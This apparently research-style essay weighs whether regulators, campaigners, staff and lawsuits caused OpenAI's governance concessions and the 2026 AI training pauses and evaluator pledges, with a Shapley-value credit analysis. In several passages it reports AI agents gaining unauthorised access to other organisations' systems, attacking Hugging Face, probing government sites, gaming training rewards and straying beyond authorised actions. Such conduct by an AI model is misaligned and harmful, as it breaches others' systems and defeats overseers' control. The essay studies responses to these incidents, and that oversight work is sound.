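The campaigners have a better claim to have affected the conditions. In May OpenAI had said nothing about the directors' duty to the mission or whether the charter would bind the new company, and it had not settled whether the nonprofit could fire directors. Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to write the mission's priority into the company's certificate of incorporation, to give the nonprofit power to fire directors and executives, and to protect both provisions from later amendment. The October certificate put the mission first, but only for safety and security. The nonprofit got the power to fire directors, but not executives, and a veto over changes that would weaken its rights. The company also had to adopt the charter, including the promise to help a rival, which the campaigners had listed among the safeguards at risk. A lawyer in Jennings' office told the Financial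 Times that the charter was "one of the key concessions that we got".

A competent government lawyer could have thought of most of this without help. Jennings' office also says that from the start it focused on the primacy of the mission and on the nonprofit's control and fair treatment. The campaigners' other two demands, to keep the profit caps and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI, failed. Except for whatever fair treatment might require, they went beyond those three priorities, which suggests that the officials decided for themselves what to require. Even so, the campaigners probably (about 65%) made at least one of the conditions stronger or more specific than it would have been, because they gave both offices a detailed draft when OpenAI's plan was vaguest.

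#### Microsoft and other investors

Investors pushed in the opposite direction. The April letter cited reports that some had made their recent investments conditional on the removal of the profit cap. In May, OpenAI announced that it was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock", and it later did so. Microsoft would previously have lost its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, but it can now use and sell AGI independently.

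The journalist Garrison Lovely argued that the revised plan largely gave OpenAI what it wanted. His argument is strong on money. If the main purpose of the restructuring was to raise capital on ordinary terms, OpenAI achieved it in exchange for promises about governance, some of which only restated what it was already doing. The argument is weaker on safety, because a committee that can stop a product worth billions is a major concession if its members use that power. Whitmer doubted that OpenAI had been struggling to attract money or talent under the old structure, but said he lacked the information to be sure.

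Investors are very probably (about 85%) the reason the profit caps disappeared, but they may also have helped the nonprofit indirectly. OpenAI wanted a structure that investors could rely on, and a deal that two attorneys general were challenging in court would have been worth much less to them. The attorneys general could therefore influence OpenAI without winning a lawsuit, as long as they could delay the deal.

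### What has become of the conditions

#### A second separate director

The nonprofit had until late October 2026 to add a second director who, like the safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September, about seven weeks early. Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop a standard method of training chatbots with human feedback. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems in line with human interests. According to *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026), he joined the safety committee and may attend company board meetings as a non-voting observer.

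Whitmer had wondered whether the seat would go to a real safety expert or a "shill". Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level, and that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. The settlement almost certainly (about 95%) explains why OpenAI filled such a seat by the autumn. The choice of someone so openly worried is harder to explain. It came weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face, and *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment published by critics a year after the settlement, suggests it may have been a public relations move. Even if it was, he has the same vote on the nonprofit's board as he would if OpenAI had chosen him for better reasons.

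The same critics accept that the appointment met the requirement, but "just barely". Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors now also sit on the company's board, including the finance executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026. Jennings' version of the condition requires at least two directors who serve only the nonprofit, which OpenAI now has. But Bonta's requires that one "current" nonprofit director, in addition to Kolter, serve only there. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, appointing a newcomer was not enough, and an existing member should have left the company's board. Bonta could read the word more loosely, and he has little reason to object, because the newcomer is better qualified to judge AI risks than most of the people he could have insisted on.

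OpenAI also had to give the company's board a majority of independent directors, but the board itself decides who counts as independent. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, documents from Musk's lawsuit showed that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the settlement. D'Angelo was one of the safety committee's four members when the restructuring took effect. Owning shares in a supplier could give a director a reason to want OpenAI to grow quickly, though it does not show that D'Angelo or anyone else acted improperly.

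#### Staff for the safety committee

In November 2025 the committee had four part-time volunteers and no permanent staff. Whitmer thought that leaving the job to them alone would be a "big failure mode", and Not For Private Gain listed full-time staff among its five signs that OpenAI was taking the settlement seriously. California's memorandum doesn't require proper staffing, although *OpenAI Report Card* describes it as a requirement of the settlement. The memorandum lets the nonprofit ask the company for staff, research and access to models free of charge, and lets the nonprofit's board decide if the two disagree about what is reasonable. But the nonprofit doesn't have to ask, so OpenAI could keep every promise it made to Bonta and still have a committee with no staff of its own.

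#### The mission and the first public report

The critics also accuse OpenAI of quietly removing safety from its mission statement. The memorandum protects the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so OpenAI could leave safety out of a description of its mission elsewhere without breaking this condition. The main clause of the 2020 certificate, as quoted by 80,000 Hours, is about ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, and a later sentence allows the nonprofit to support efforts to develop the technology safely. Still, the critics have a point, because the old subsidiary's governing agreement referred to "safe" AGI, while the new company's mission must match the nonprofit's.

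The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which made the first one due by about the end of October 2026. The condition sets few requirements for the report's contents. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to disclose the terms of the nonprofit's right to extra shares, the September 2024 resolution on the safety committee's powers, and how OpenAI would apply its promise to help a rival. The attorneys general required far less than this, so a report could omit all three, satisfy the condition, and still leave the public unable to judge what it received in return for the old structure.

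#### Meetings with the attorneys general

Members of a committee of the nonprofit's board must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior executives four times a year. The memorandum does not require anyone to disclose whether they met or what they discussed, so outsiders have little way to check this. Bonta's willingness to use his other powers is easier to see. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, his office announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. The settlement may have made the investigation easier by giving his staff regular contact with OpenAI's executives, but an attack on another company could have prompted an inquiry anyway.

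#### The power to halt a release

OpenAI has held back at least one major model since the settlement. On 28 September 2026, shortly after pausing the training of its most advanced models, it said it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The article attributes the delay to concerns among OpenAI's researchers and does not mention the nonprofit's committee.

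That makes it only slightly more likely that the company's own managers made the decision to delay the model. A committee that can block a release seldom needs to do so formally, because managers who expect a refusal will withdraw the model first, and they would probably announce the delay just as Jain did. The delay would be clear evidence of the nonprofit's power only if managers had wanted to release the model and the committee had stopped them. The memorandum does not require the committee to announce that it has blocked a release, so the public might learn of it only from a leak or a lawsuit.

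## How should credit be divided when several parties pushed at once?

Two attorneys general, a coalition of campaigners and a takeover bid from Elon Musk all gave OpenAI reasons to keep its nonprofit in control. Anyone deciding whom to fund next time has to divide credit for that result among them. Asking what would have happened without a particular party is a sensible way to assess that party's contribution, but the answers for different parties cannot be added together.

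### Removing one party at a time

Suppose an AI company faces pressure from regulators (R), campaigners (C) and a rival company's lawsuit (L) to make a change it would never make on its own. The table gives the chance that each combination would produce the change, using invented figures.

| Who presses the company | Chance of the change |
|---|---|
| R | 0.4 |
| C | 0.05 |
| L | 0.05 |
| R and C | 0.8 |
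| R and L | 0.5 |
| C and L | 0.1 |
| R, C and L | 0.9 |

Without the regulators, the chance falls from 0.9 to 0.1, a drop of 0.8. Without the campaigners it falls to 0.5, a drop of 0.4, and without the lawsuit to 0.8, a drop of 0.1. These drops total 1.3, although the three parties together raised the chance by only 0.9.

The excess arises because the regulators and campaigners achieve more together (0.8) than separately (0.45 in total). The bonus of 0.35 disappears if either leaves, so each gets credit for all of it. The regulators and the lawsuit share another bonus of 0.05, and counting each bonus twice accounts for the extra 0.4.

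All three answers can be right. Someone who pulls a drowning child from a pond, calls an ambulance and gives first aid may have needed to do all three, but she has saved only one child. Similarly, the probabilities that the attorneys general, the campaigners and Musk were each necessary to OpenAI's reversal could add up to more than 100%.

When a change is overdetermined, crediting each party only with what would not have happened without it gives too little credit in total. If a campaign and a court order were each enough to force a change, removing either leaves the change in place, so each gets zero. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. Either would have done it without the other, so by this method neither contributed anything. The method can also excuse harm. In another of Sempere's examples, ten people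 each release a copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the first release does all the damage. By this method none of the ten is responsible, because the other nine would have caused the damage anyway.

### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a different calculation in the early 1950s. It treats the parties as arriving one at a time. A party's Shapley value is the average of what it adds on arrival, across every possible order. Three parties can arrive in six orders, and the campaigners' share works out as follows.

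| Order of arrival | Chance before C arrives | Chance after | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, C, L | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| R, L, C | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| L, R, C | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| C, R, L | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C, L, R | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| L, C, R | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The last column adds up to 1.35, and dividing by six gives 0.225. The same steps give the regulators 0.6 and the lawsuit 0.075, so the three shares add up to 0.9. In this example, each party gets what it could achieve alone plus half of any bonus it shares with another. In the overdetermined case, the campaign and the court order get half the credit each, and each person who released GPT-2 gets a tenth of the blame.

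The Shapley value is the only way of dividing credit that meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Parties that contribute equally to every combination get equal shares.
- A party that never adds anything gets nothing.
- If two results are added together, each party's share of the sum is the sum of its shares.

The condition about parties that add nothing does not follow from the other three, although Sempere suggests it does. Splitting the total equally among everyone, including bystanders, would satisfy those three but violate this one.

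The order in which the parties arrived does not affect their shares of the credit. Sempere counts this as an advantage, because a donor cannot claim full credit for a project by waiting to give the last dollar. Likewise, a campaign group cannot claim full credit for a concession by joining after regulators have done most of the work.

### If the campaigners moved the regulators

These figures assume that the regulators would have acted even without a campaign. If they acted only because of the campaign, they contribute nothing without it, so the chance for R falls from 0.4 to 0 and the chance for R and L falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The other figures stay the same.

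| | Regulators | Campaigners | Lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators would have acted anyway | 0.6 | 0.225 | 0.075 |
| Regulators acted only because of the campaign | 0.392 | 0.442 | 0.067 |

The campaigners' share nearly doubles and overtakes the regulators'. The regulators still get a large share, because the campaigners would have achieved little without them.

An analyst who is unsure which version is right can average the two, weighting each by its probability. If they are equally likely, the campaigners' share is 0.33. In OpenAI's case the second version deserves little weight, because both attorneys general had begun their reviews before the campaigners' April 2025 petition. Giving it a 10% weight would raise the campaigners' share only from 0.225 to about 0.25.

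### Should a donor use these shares?

Sempere argues that people who each try to maximise the difference they make can do worse as a group. For example, twenty people might choose between a joint project worth 100, which fails if anyone is missing, and separate projects worth 10 each. Because the joint project depends on every member, each can claim the full 100, which is more than 10, so everyone joins and the total is 100. The Shapley value of joining is only 5, an equal share of the 100. People who compare that with 10 work separately and produce 200.

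*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* goes further and calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for situations in which people cooperate, but other donors dispute this. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project worth 15, or separately fund two $1,000 projects worth 10 each. If they decide together, they should choose the separate projects. But if Bob has already paid for half of the joint project, Alice can either complete it and gain 15 or fund a separate project and gain 10. If she counted only an equal share of the 15, which is 7.5, she would choose the worse option.

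Defenders of the Shapley value reply that Bob's payment is already fixed, so Alice is the only party left and her Shapley value is the full 15. This is correct, but her Shapley value then equals the difference she makes, so it helps only when other people's decisions are still open. They are open more often than donors assume, because large funders give every year and others adjust to what they do. A foundation that always treats other funders' plans as fixed may be displacing money they would have given.

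Using Shapley values can also lead too many groups to join in. Suppose three groups are each considering a campaign that costs 2 and has an independent 50% chance of winning a concession worth 8. One campaign produces an expected net gain of 2, and so do two, but three produce only 1, because the third adds an expected benefit of 1 at a cost of 2. With three groups, each one's Shapley value is 1/3. If groups join whenever their Shapley value is positive, all three would campaign, even though a donor should refuse to fund the third.

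The donor therefore needs marginal credit, which is what the next contribution would add. Average credit, a group's share of past wins divided by what it spent, is easier to estimate and is often used instead. This substitution works for mosquito nets, because the next net does about as much good as the last. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, explain that it fails when benefits are "lumpy", for example when a company gives in only once pressure passes some threshold. The contribution that crosses the threshold then appears to produce the whole concession, and earlier ones appear to add nothing.

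A donor who does not know where the threshold lies can still treat her donation as a gamble. If she thinks the threshold is equally likely to be at any of 200 levels of pressure, each extra unit has a one in 200 chance of being decisive. Côté and Steuwer doubt that such estimates are reliable, because there are often few similar cases. AI companies have this problem, since only a handful matter. Côté and Steuwer also point out that a method that cannot measure lumpy benefits cannot show that campaigns do less good than mosquito nets. They conclude that donors should accept a longer and vaguer list of good options.

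#### The inputs are guesses

Three parties require seven estimates, one for each combination, and ten parties require 1,023. Only the combination with everyone present actually happens, and only once, so the analyst has to imagine the rest. If the regulators' chance of success alone were 0.7 instead of 0.4, and their chance alongside the lawsuit were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the campaigners' share would fall from 0.225 to 0.075. Two informed people could easily disagree by that much about what a regulator would have done. Evidence that emerges after the change can narrow the disagreement, through the same updating rule used for a single cause.

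The shares also depend on who counts as one party. Sempere imagines a charity that sends vaccination reminders, which lead to another 500,000 vaccinations in an Indian state. If the government counts as one party, the charity's share is 250,000. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share is about 45,000.

The same thing happens in the invented example if there are two regulators. If the company would yield only to both regulators together, the campaigners' share falls from 0.225 to 0.167. If either regulator would have been enough, their share rises to 0.283. Campaigners could also raise their combined share by counting themselves as several indispensable groups. An analyst who publishes Shapley values should therefore say how she chose the parties and test other groupings.

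### What charity evaluators do

Evaluators and funders mostly assess one organisation at a time. *GWWC's 2020–2022 impact evaluation*, for example, compares what happened with Giving What We Can's best guess of what would have happened if it had never existed. Giving What We Can encourages people to give to effective charities, and those charities could run the same test and count the same donations. Both results could be right, but a funder who added them would count some of the money twice.

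GiveWell also gives weight to what would have happened otherwise. Sempere links this to GiveWell's decision to list the Iodine Global Network as a "standout" charity but not fully recommend it. If another organisation would have taken the network's place, removing the network would make no difference, but its Shapley value would be half the benefit.

Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities to donors, has more experience with campaigns against companies. From 2014 to 2018 it estimated how many animals each charity spared per dollar. Because these models had limitations, it replaced them with a qualitative assessment in 2019. In 2022 it began to score charities on their recent achievements and what these had cost, according to its *Recommendation Criteria for Animal Advocacy Charities*. The criteria contain no rule for splitting a win between several groups. By 2025 staff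 were again using rough numerical estimates to help choose 12 charities for full review, according to *Announcing the animal charities under evaluation in 2025*.

The missing rule matters because many of these groups work together. Animal Charity Evaluators' *The Humane League* reports that the League would use further donations partly to expand grants and regional teams in the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition with member groups in other countries. If a member in Latvia persuaded a supermarket to stop selling eggs from caged hens, both the member and the League could reasonably list the win. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Considered Charities 2025* rates one recommended charity's record of holding companies to their promises as comparable with the League's. That comparison is fair only if the evaluator counts shared wins the same way for both charities.

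An evaluator can avoid dividing credit by adding up all the groups' spending and wins to get the average return for the whole movement. However, this average may overstate what the next dollar would achieve, since campaigners tend to start with the companies most likely to give in. It may also understate it, because early spending built organisations and skills that later campaigns can reuse.

No charity evaluator or funder appears to have published a numerical division of credit for a campaign aimed at an AI company. An evaluator who tried would probably learn more from a range than from a single figure. The range would be wide, because the shares above change substantially when one or two inputs change.

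### When moderates and protesters credit each other

*Corporate campaigns*, a study of campaign tactics by animal advocates, distinguishes cooperative approaches, such as offering a company technical help, from adversarial ones, such as hostile publicity. Groups often specialise in one or the other. A moderate group may say that protesters made executives more willing to talk, while the protesters say that the moderates gave the company a respectable way to give in. Confrontational groups can help or hurt moderates' chances of success, which sociologists call the radical flank effect.

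Suppose, again with invented figures, that moderates alone have a 0.2 chance of winning a concession, protesters alone have 0.1, and the two together have 0.5. Both groups are right that the other helped, since removing the moderates lowers the chance by 0.4 and removing the protesters lowers it by 0.3. But these reductions add up to 0.7, which is more than the 0.5 chance the groups have together. The Shapley values are 0.3 for the moderates and 0.2 for the protesters.

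Now suppose the protests anger executives, so that the chance of success with both groups is only 0.15, less than if the moderates had worked alone. The protesters' Shapley value is still positive, at 0.025, because they would have had some chance of success without the moderates. A donor who looked only at the Shapley value would fund protests that do harm. She would avoid this mistake by asking what the protests add to the moderates' work, which is −0.05.

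The groups' praise for each other is weak evidence of whether protest helped or hurt the moderates, because it also supports each group's own claim to have mattered. The company's behaviour is better evidence, such as whether executives responded to a protest by calling moderates they had been ignoring or by cancelling a scheduled meeting.

Sometimes one group uses two tactics, as PauseAI did with its protest outside Google DeepMind and the parliamentarians' letter. The letter probably did more than the protest to get Google to name its outside testers, but the protest may have helped by making some signatories more willing to sign.

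## Did pressure cause the training pauses and evaluator pledges of 2026?

In the second half of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped some work on its newest models and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Campaigners had been marching for a pause, staff had signed a public letter, and Florida was suing OpenAI. But incidents that both companies disclosed that summer were an obvious rival explanation. During security tests, their AI agents had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems.

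| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its incident |
| 23 July | Anthropic halts outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities |
| 28 July | Staff of several AI companies publish a letter, "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training |
| 31 August | Anthropic describes its own pauses |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a slower pace and promises to embed outside evaluators; Sam Altman promises the same for OpenAI |
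| 20 September | OpenAI pauses again |
| 28 September | News breaks that OpenAI is shelving the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | Six companies sign an accord at the White House |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces the first evaluators with employee-level access |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces agreements with four evaluators |

The dates are hard to interpret because the incidents also caused much of the criticism. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, wrote that until the July incident he would have opposed forcing companies to slow down for its own sake. When one event prompts both criticism and a change by the company, the two will occur close together even if the criticism had no effect.

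### The pauses in July and August

Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure prompted its own investigation, and it halted the outside tests two days later. The staff letter appeared five days after that. It had more than 1,200 signatures, so it must have been circulating earlier, and Anthropic's executives may have known about it. But according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, and halting security tests at one company does not meet that request.

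The way the halt ended also suggests that Anthropic was repairing a fault. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had restarted the outside tests after adding monitoring and asking testers to follow a set of safety practices. It had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for several weeks. By 31 August most of that training had resumed, though some high-risk parts were still awaiting review.

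Anthropic had interrupted its work before the July halt, at times when few outsiders could have known there was a problem. In February it discarded three days of training after a model showed signs of gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The only source for these accounts is Anthropic, which gave them when it had good reason to want to look careful. If they are true, the July halt looks less unusual. Outside pressure was very unlikely (about 5%) to have been necessary for that halt.

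OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August but had decided on it earlier. By 30 July Altman had said that the breach forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In the August announcement, OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes this to the breach and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

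A security failure is an embarrassing reason to give, which makes it more believable. OpenAI also reported that its response brought significant costs and delays to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring added 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. The pause did not resemble what the July marchers had asked for, since OpenAI stopped alone and did not promise to stop again if its rivals did. It began the large run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Outside pressure is unlikely (about 10%) to have been necessary for the August pause.

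Criticism may well have affected how much the companies said about their pauses. A company can delay a training run without telling anyone, and Anthropic's post mentions both the growing discussion of pacing and the staff letter. There is perhaps an even chance that both companies would have disclosed much less without the criticism.

### OpenAI's September pause and the shelved model

OpenAI paused training a second time on 20 September, after an internal research model briefly gained limited internet access. The KQED version of an Associated Press report, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), instead links the pause to agents that had probed government websites. In both accounts, the actions of OpenAI's own models triggered the pause.

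OpenAI's second pause covered training and evaluation of its most capable models. It lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reported that OpenAI resumed on 1 October after barring internet access during training of its frontier models.

By September, OpenAI faced more outside pressure, including Florida's request for a court order and California's investigation. This might have led it to stop more of its work, or stop it sooner, than it otherwise would have. That raises the chance that outside pressure was necessary for the September pause to about 15%. The chance is still low because OpenAI had treated a similar problem in much the same way in July.

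OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Pressure could have raised the standard a model had to meet. A model that strays from its instructions a little too often might have been good enough to release a year earlier, before a mistake could bring lawsuits and front-page coverage. But the incidents also gave OpenAI's own researchers a reason to be stricter. Outside pressure was probably not necessary here either, with about a 20% chance that it was. Better evidence would be the pass mark OpenAI used for earlier models and the date of any change to it.

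### Staff pressure and outside pressure

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives, including Amodei, had signed the employee letter "Pacing the Frontier". The letter was therefore not a simple case of workers confronting their bosses, and a chief executive who signed it was hardly giving in to it. Mowshowitz noticed that senior people signed at a much higher rate than other staff, and that the organisers seemed to have concentrated on them.

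In a response to the letter that Mowshowitz reprinted, OpenAI said the world might need to slow AI development "at some point in the future" and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. The statement did not commit OpenAI to any immediate action, although the company had already paused some of its own training. The letter therefore probably did little to cause the pauses. It may have done more to bring about the September pledges, by showing executives that many of their colleagues would welcome a slowdown.

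Resignations are harder to classify as staff or outside pressure. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Amodei's September essay came after the departure of researchers who had voiced concern about the threat AI poses to human existence. An employee who argues for caution in a meeting is applying staff pressure. If she resigns and says the same thing to a reporter, she is applying outside pressure, but the company may be worried because her former colleagues agree with her. Executives' private messages from early September might show whether they were more worried about losing staff or about bad publicity. Without those messages, it seems somewhat more likely (about 60%) that staff concern influenced Anthropic more than outside campaigns did, because the company depends on a small number of researchers and the marchers' main demand was for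 something else.

### The promise to embed evaluators

Evaluators had usually tested AI models from outside the company, shortly before release. An embedded evaluator works inside it for a period and can examine how it trains, monitors and uses its models. Amodei promised to host such evaluators and said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

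Both companies were already familiar with the idea. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came out of a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit, which tests AI models, access to their most capable internal models. As part of that work, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. Amodei had also argued for outside testing before the incidents became public. The Decoder summarised his June proposal, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, as mandatory testing by qualified third parties, with a government agency able to block dangerous models.

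An analyst might start with a 30% probability that Anthropic would not have made its pledge within a year without outside pressure. She might judge the timing, soon after the resignations and a summer of criticism, to be twice as likely if pressure was necessary as if it was not, and the earlier pilot and Amodei's earlier views, taken together, to be half as likely. These judgments cancel out, leaving her at 30%. But pressure could have hurried a pledge that was coming anyway, or led Amodei to promise more, such as the right to publish. It probably did at least one of these (about 65%).

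Competition explains the timing of OpenAI's pledge. Altman made it on the same day Amodei made his, and very probably (about 90%) would not have made it that day if Amodei had not. There is about an even chance that OpenAI would not have followed without outside pressure. It had the more notorious incident and more officials investigating it, so refusing what its main rival had just offered would have looked bad.

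### Did the companies lead and the critics follow?

On one view, the companies acted ahead of their critics. They had given METR access before the summer, they stopped work on their own initiative, and their leaders asked governments to help slow everyone down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described a Trump administration that largely resisted binding rules while people at the companies warned of losing control. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had made its models safe enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer, and that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quoted him six days before Amodei's essay appeared. The San Francisco protest of 17 September, which demanded a pause until safeguards improved, came after both pieces.

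This view is persuasive about the pauses but weaker on the pledges, because critics had been asking companies to let independent testers in for years. PauseAI UK's 2025 letter to Google DeepMind was partly about this. Long argument from outsiders may also have shaped what Amodei and Pachocki believe, and comparing dates would not detect such a slow influence. Anthropic's conduct also did not always match its leaders' worries. In February, as Semafor reported, it had dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

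Sceptics of the companies offered less flattering explanations. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) listed complaints that the staff letter was virtue signalling, or an attempt to win rules that suit the companies being regulated, known as regulatory capture. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out.

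Expected regulation is a plausible motive for the pledges. If a company thinks outside inspection is coming, volunteering early lets it choose the first inspectors and help write the standards. Expected regulation explains the pauses less well, since a pause costs money immediately and the White House was not threatening to impose one.

The prospect of a stock market listing helps to explain both why the companies offered to host evaluators and why they then tried to control what those evaluators could publish. Reuters describes the companies as seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible listings. Investors may pay more for a company that outsiders have examined, but a damaging report shortly before a listing, or a leaked trade secret, could be very expensive.

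### The White House accord

On 29 September Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess it, and a committee of independent directors oversee the results. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord carries no penalties, sets no detailed standards and names no auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called the question of who audits the auditors a giant loophole, though she runs a firm that sells such audits.

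NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to expand their work with outside evaluators when they signed the accord. The accord added little for them, and mattered more because it extended a version of that promise to four other companies.

The accord probably (about 70%) would not have happened without public alarm and calls for regulation, since the White House presented it as an answer to both. But many critics wanted laws, and the administration offered voluntary promises instead, so the companies may have gained more from the accord than their critics did.

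### What access did the evaluators get?

On 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' sources. By 8 October Anthropic had become more flexible with some of them, and its announcement a week later was close to what Amodei had promised. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe the two most detailed arrangements. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is working at OpenAI.

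| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with company hardware and office space | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
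| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings; it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | Two public reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential material, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |

The evaluators probably (about 70%) contributed to the change in Anthropic's position. They could refuse to take part, and a group of them had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Amodei had also publicly promised that there would be no editorial control, so they could hold him to it. Reuters reported on the negotiations after the shift, but it may have sent Anthropic questions beforehand. Anthropic disputes part of this account, saying that "significant control" did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

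Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The evaluators' letter objected to this kind of relationship.

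OpenAI's agreements fall further short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised. Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve the company before a substantive conversation with anyone else. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who runs the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. These limits matter more because two of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October believe it dismissed them over how they communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

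METR also has an agreement with OpenAI to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. The third organisation, Transluce, will examine OpenAI's own safety tests, and the fourth, Goodfire, will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work.

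OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by the AI policy research group GovAI, offers one possible standard. It recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. A four-month pilot with two reports falls well short of that, although it goes beyond the six days that outside investigators spent at OpenAI after the July incident.

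ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* argued that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act, and cited OpenAI's statement that the assessments "also support" its commitments under the accord. That statement is weak evidence of pressure, because a company can mention a commitment it would have met anyway. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in the same week, is not a good explanation either, since OpenAI had said in October that it was finalising the contracts and would announce them within weeks. Mowshowitz thought no one was forcing the company to do anything. He also noticed that OpenAI mentioned the accord but not Altman's pledge. The accord requires only an independent evaluator, so OpenAI can satisfy it without giving anyone employee-level access.

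If OpenAI widens the access later, it will be easier to tell whether critics caused the change, because Von Arx and others have named specific things that are missing, including Slack and unrestricted conversations with staff. A company acting on its own plans might add more assessors or extend the pilot. Giving assessors access to its Slack messages would be good evidence that the critics had won something.

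## Which lists of wins and reversals exist, and what do they leave out?

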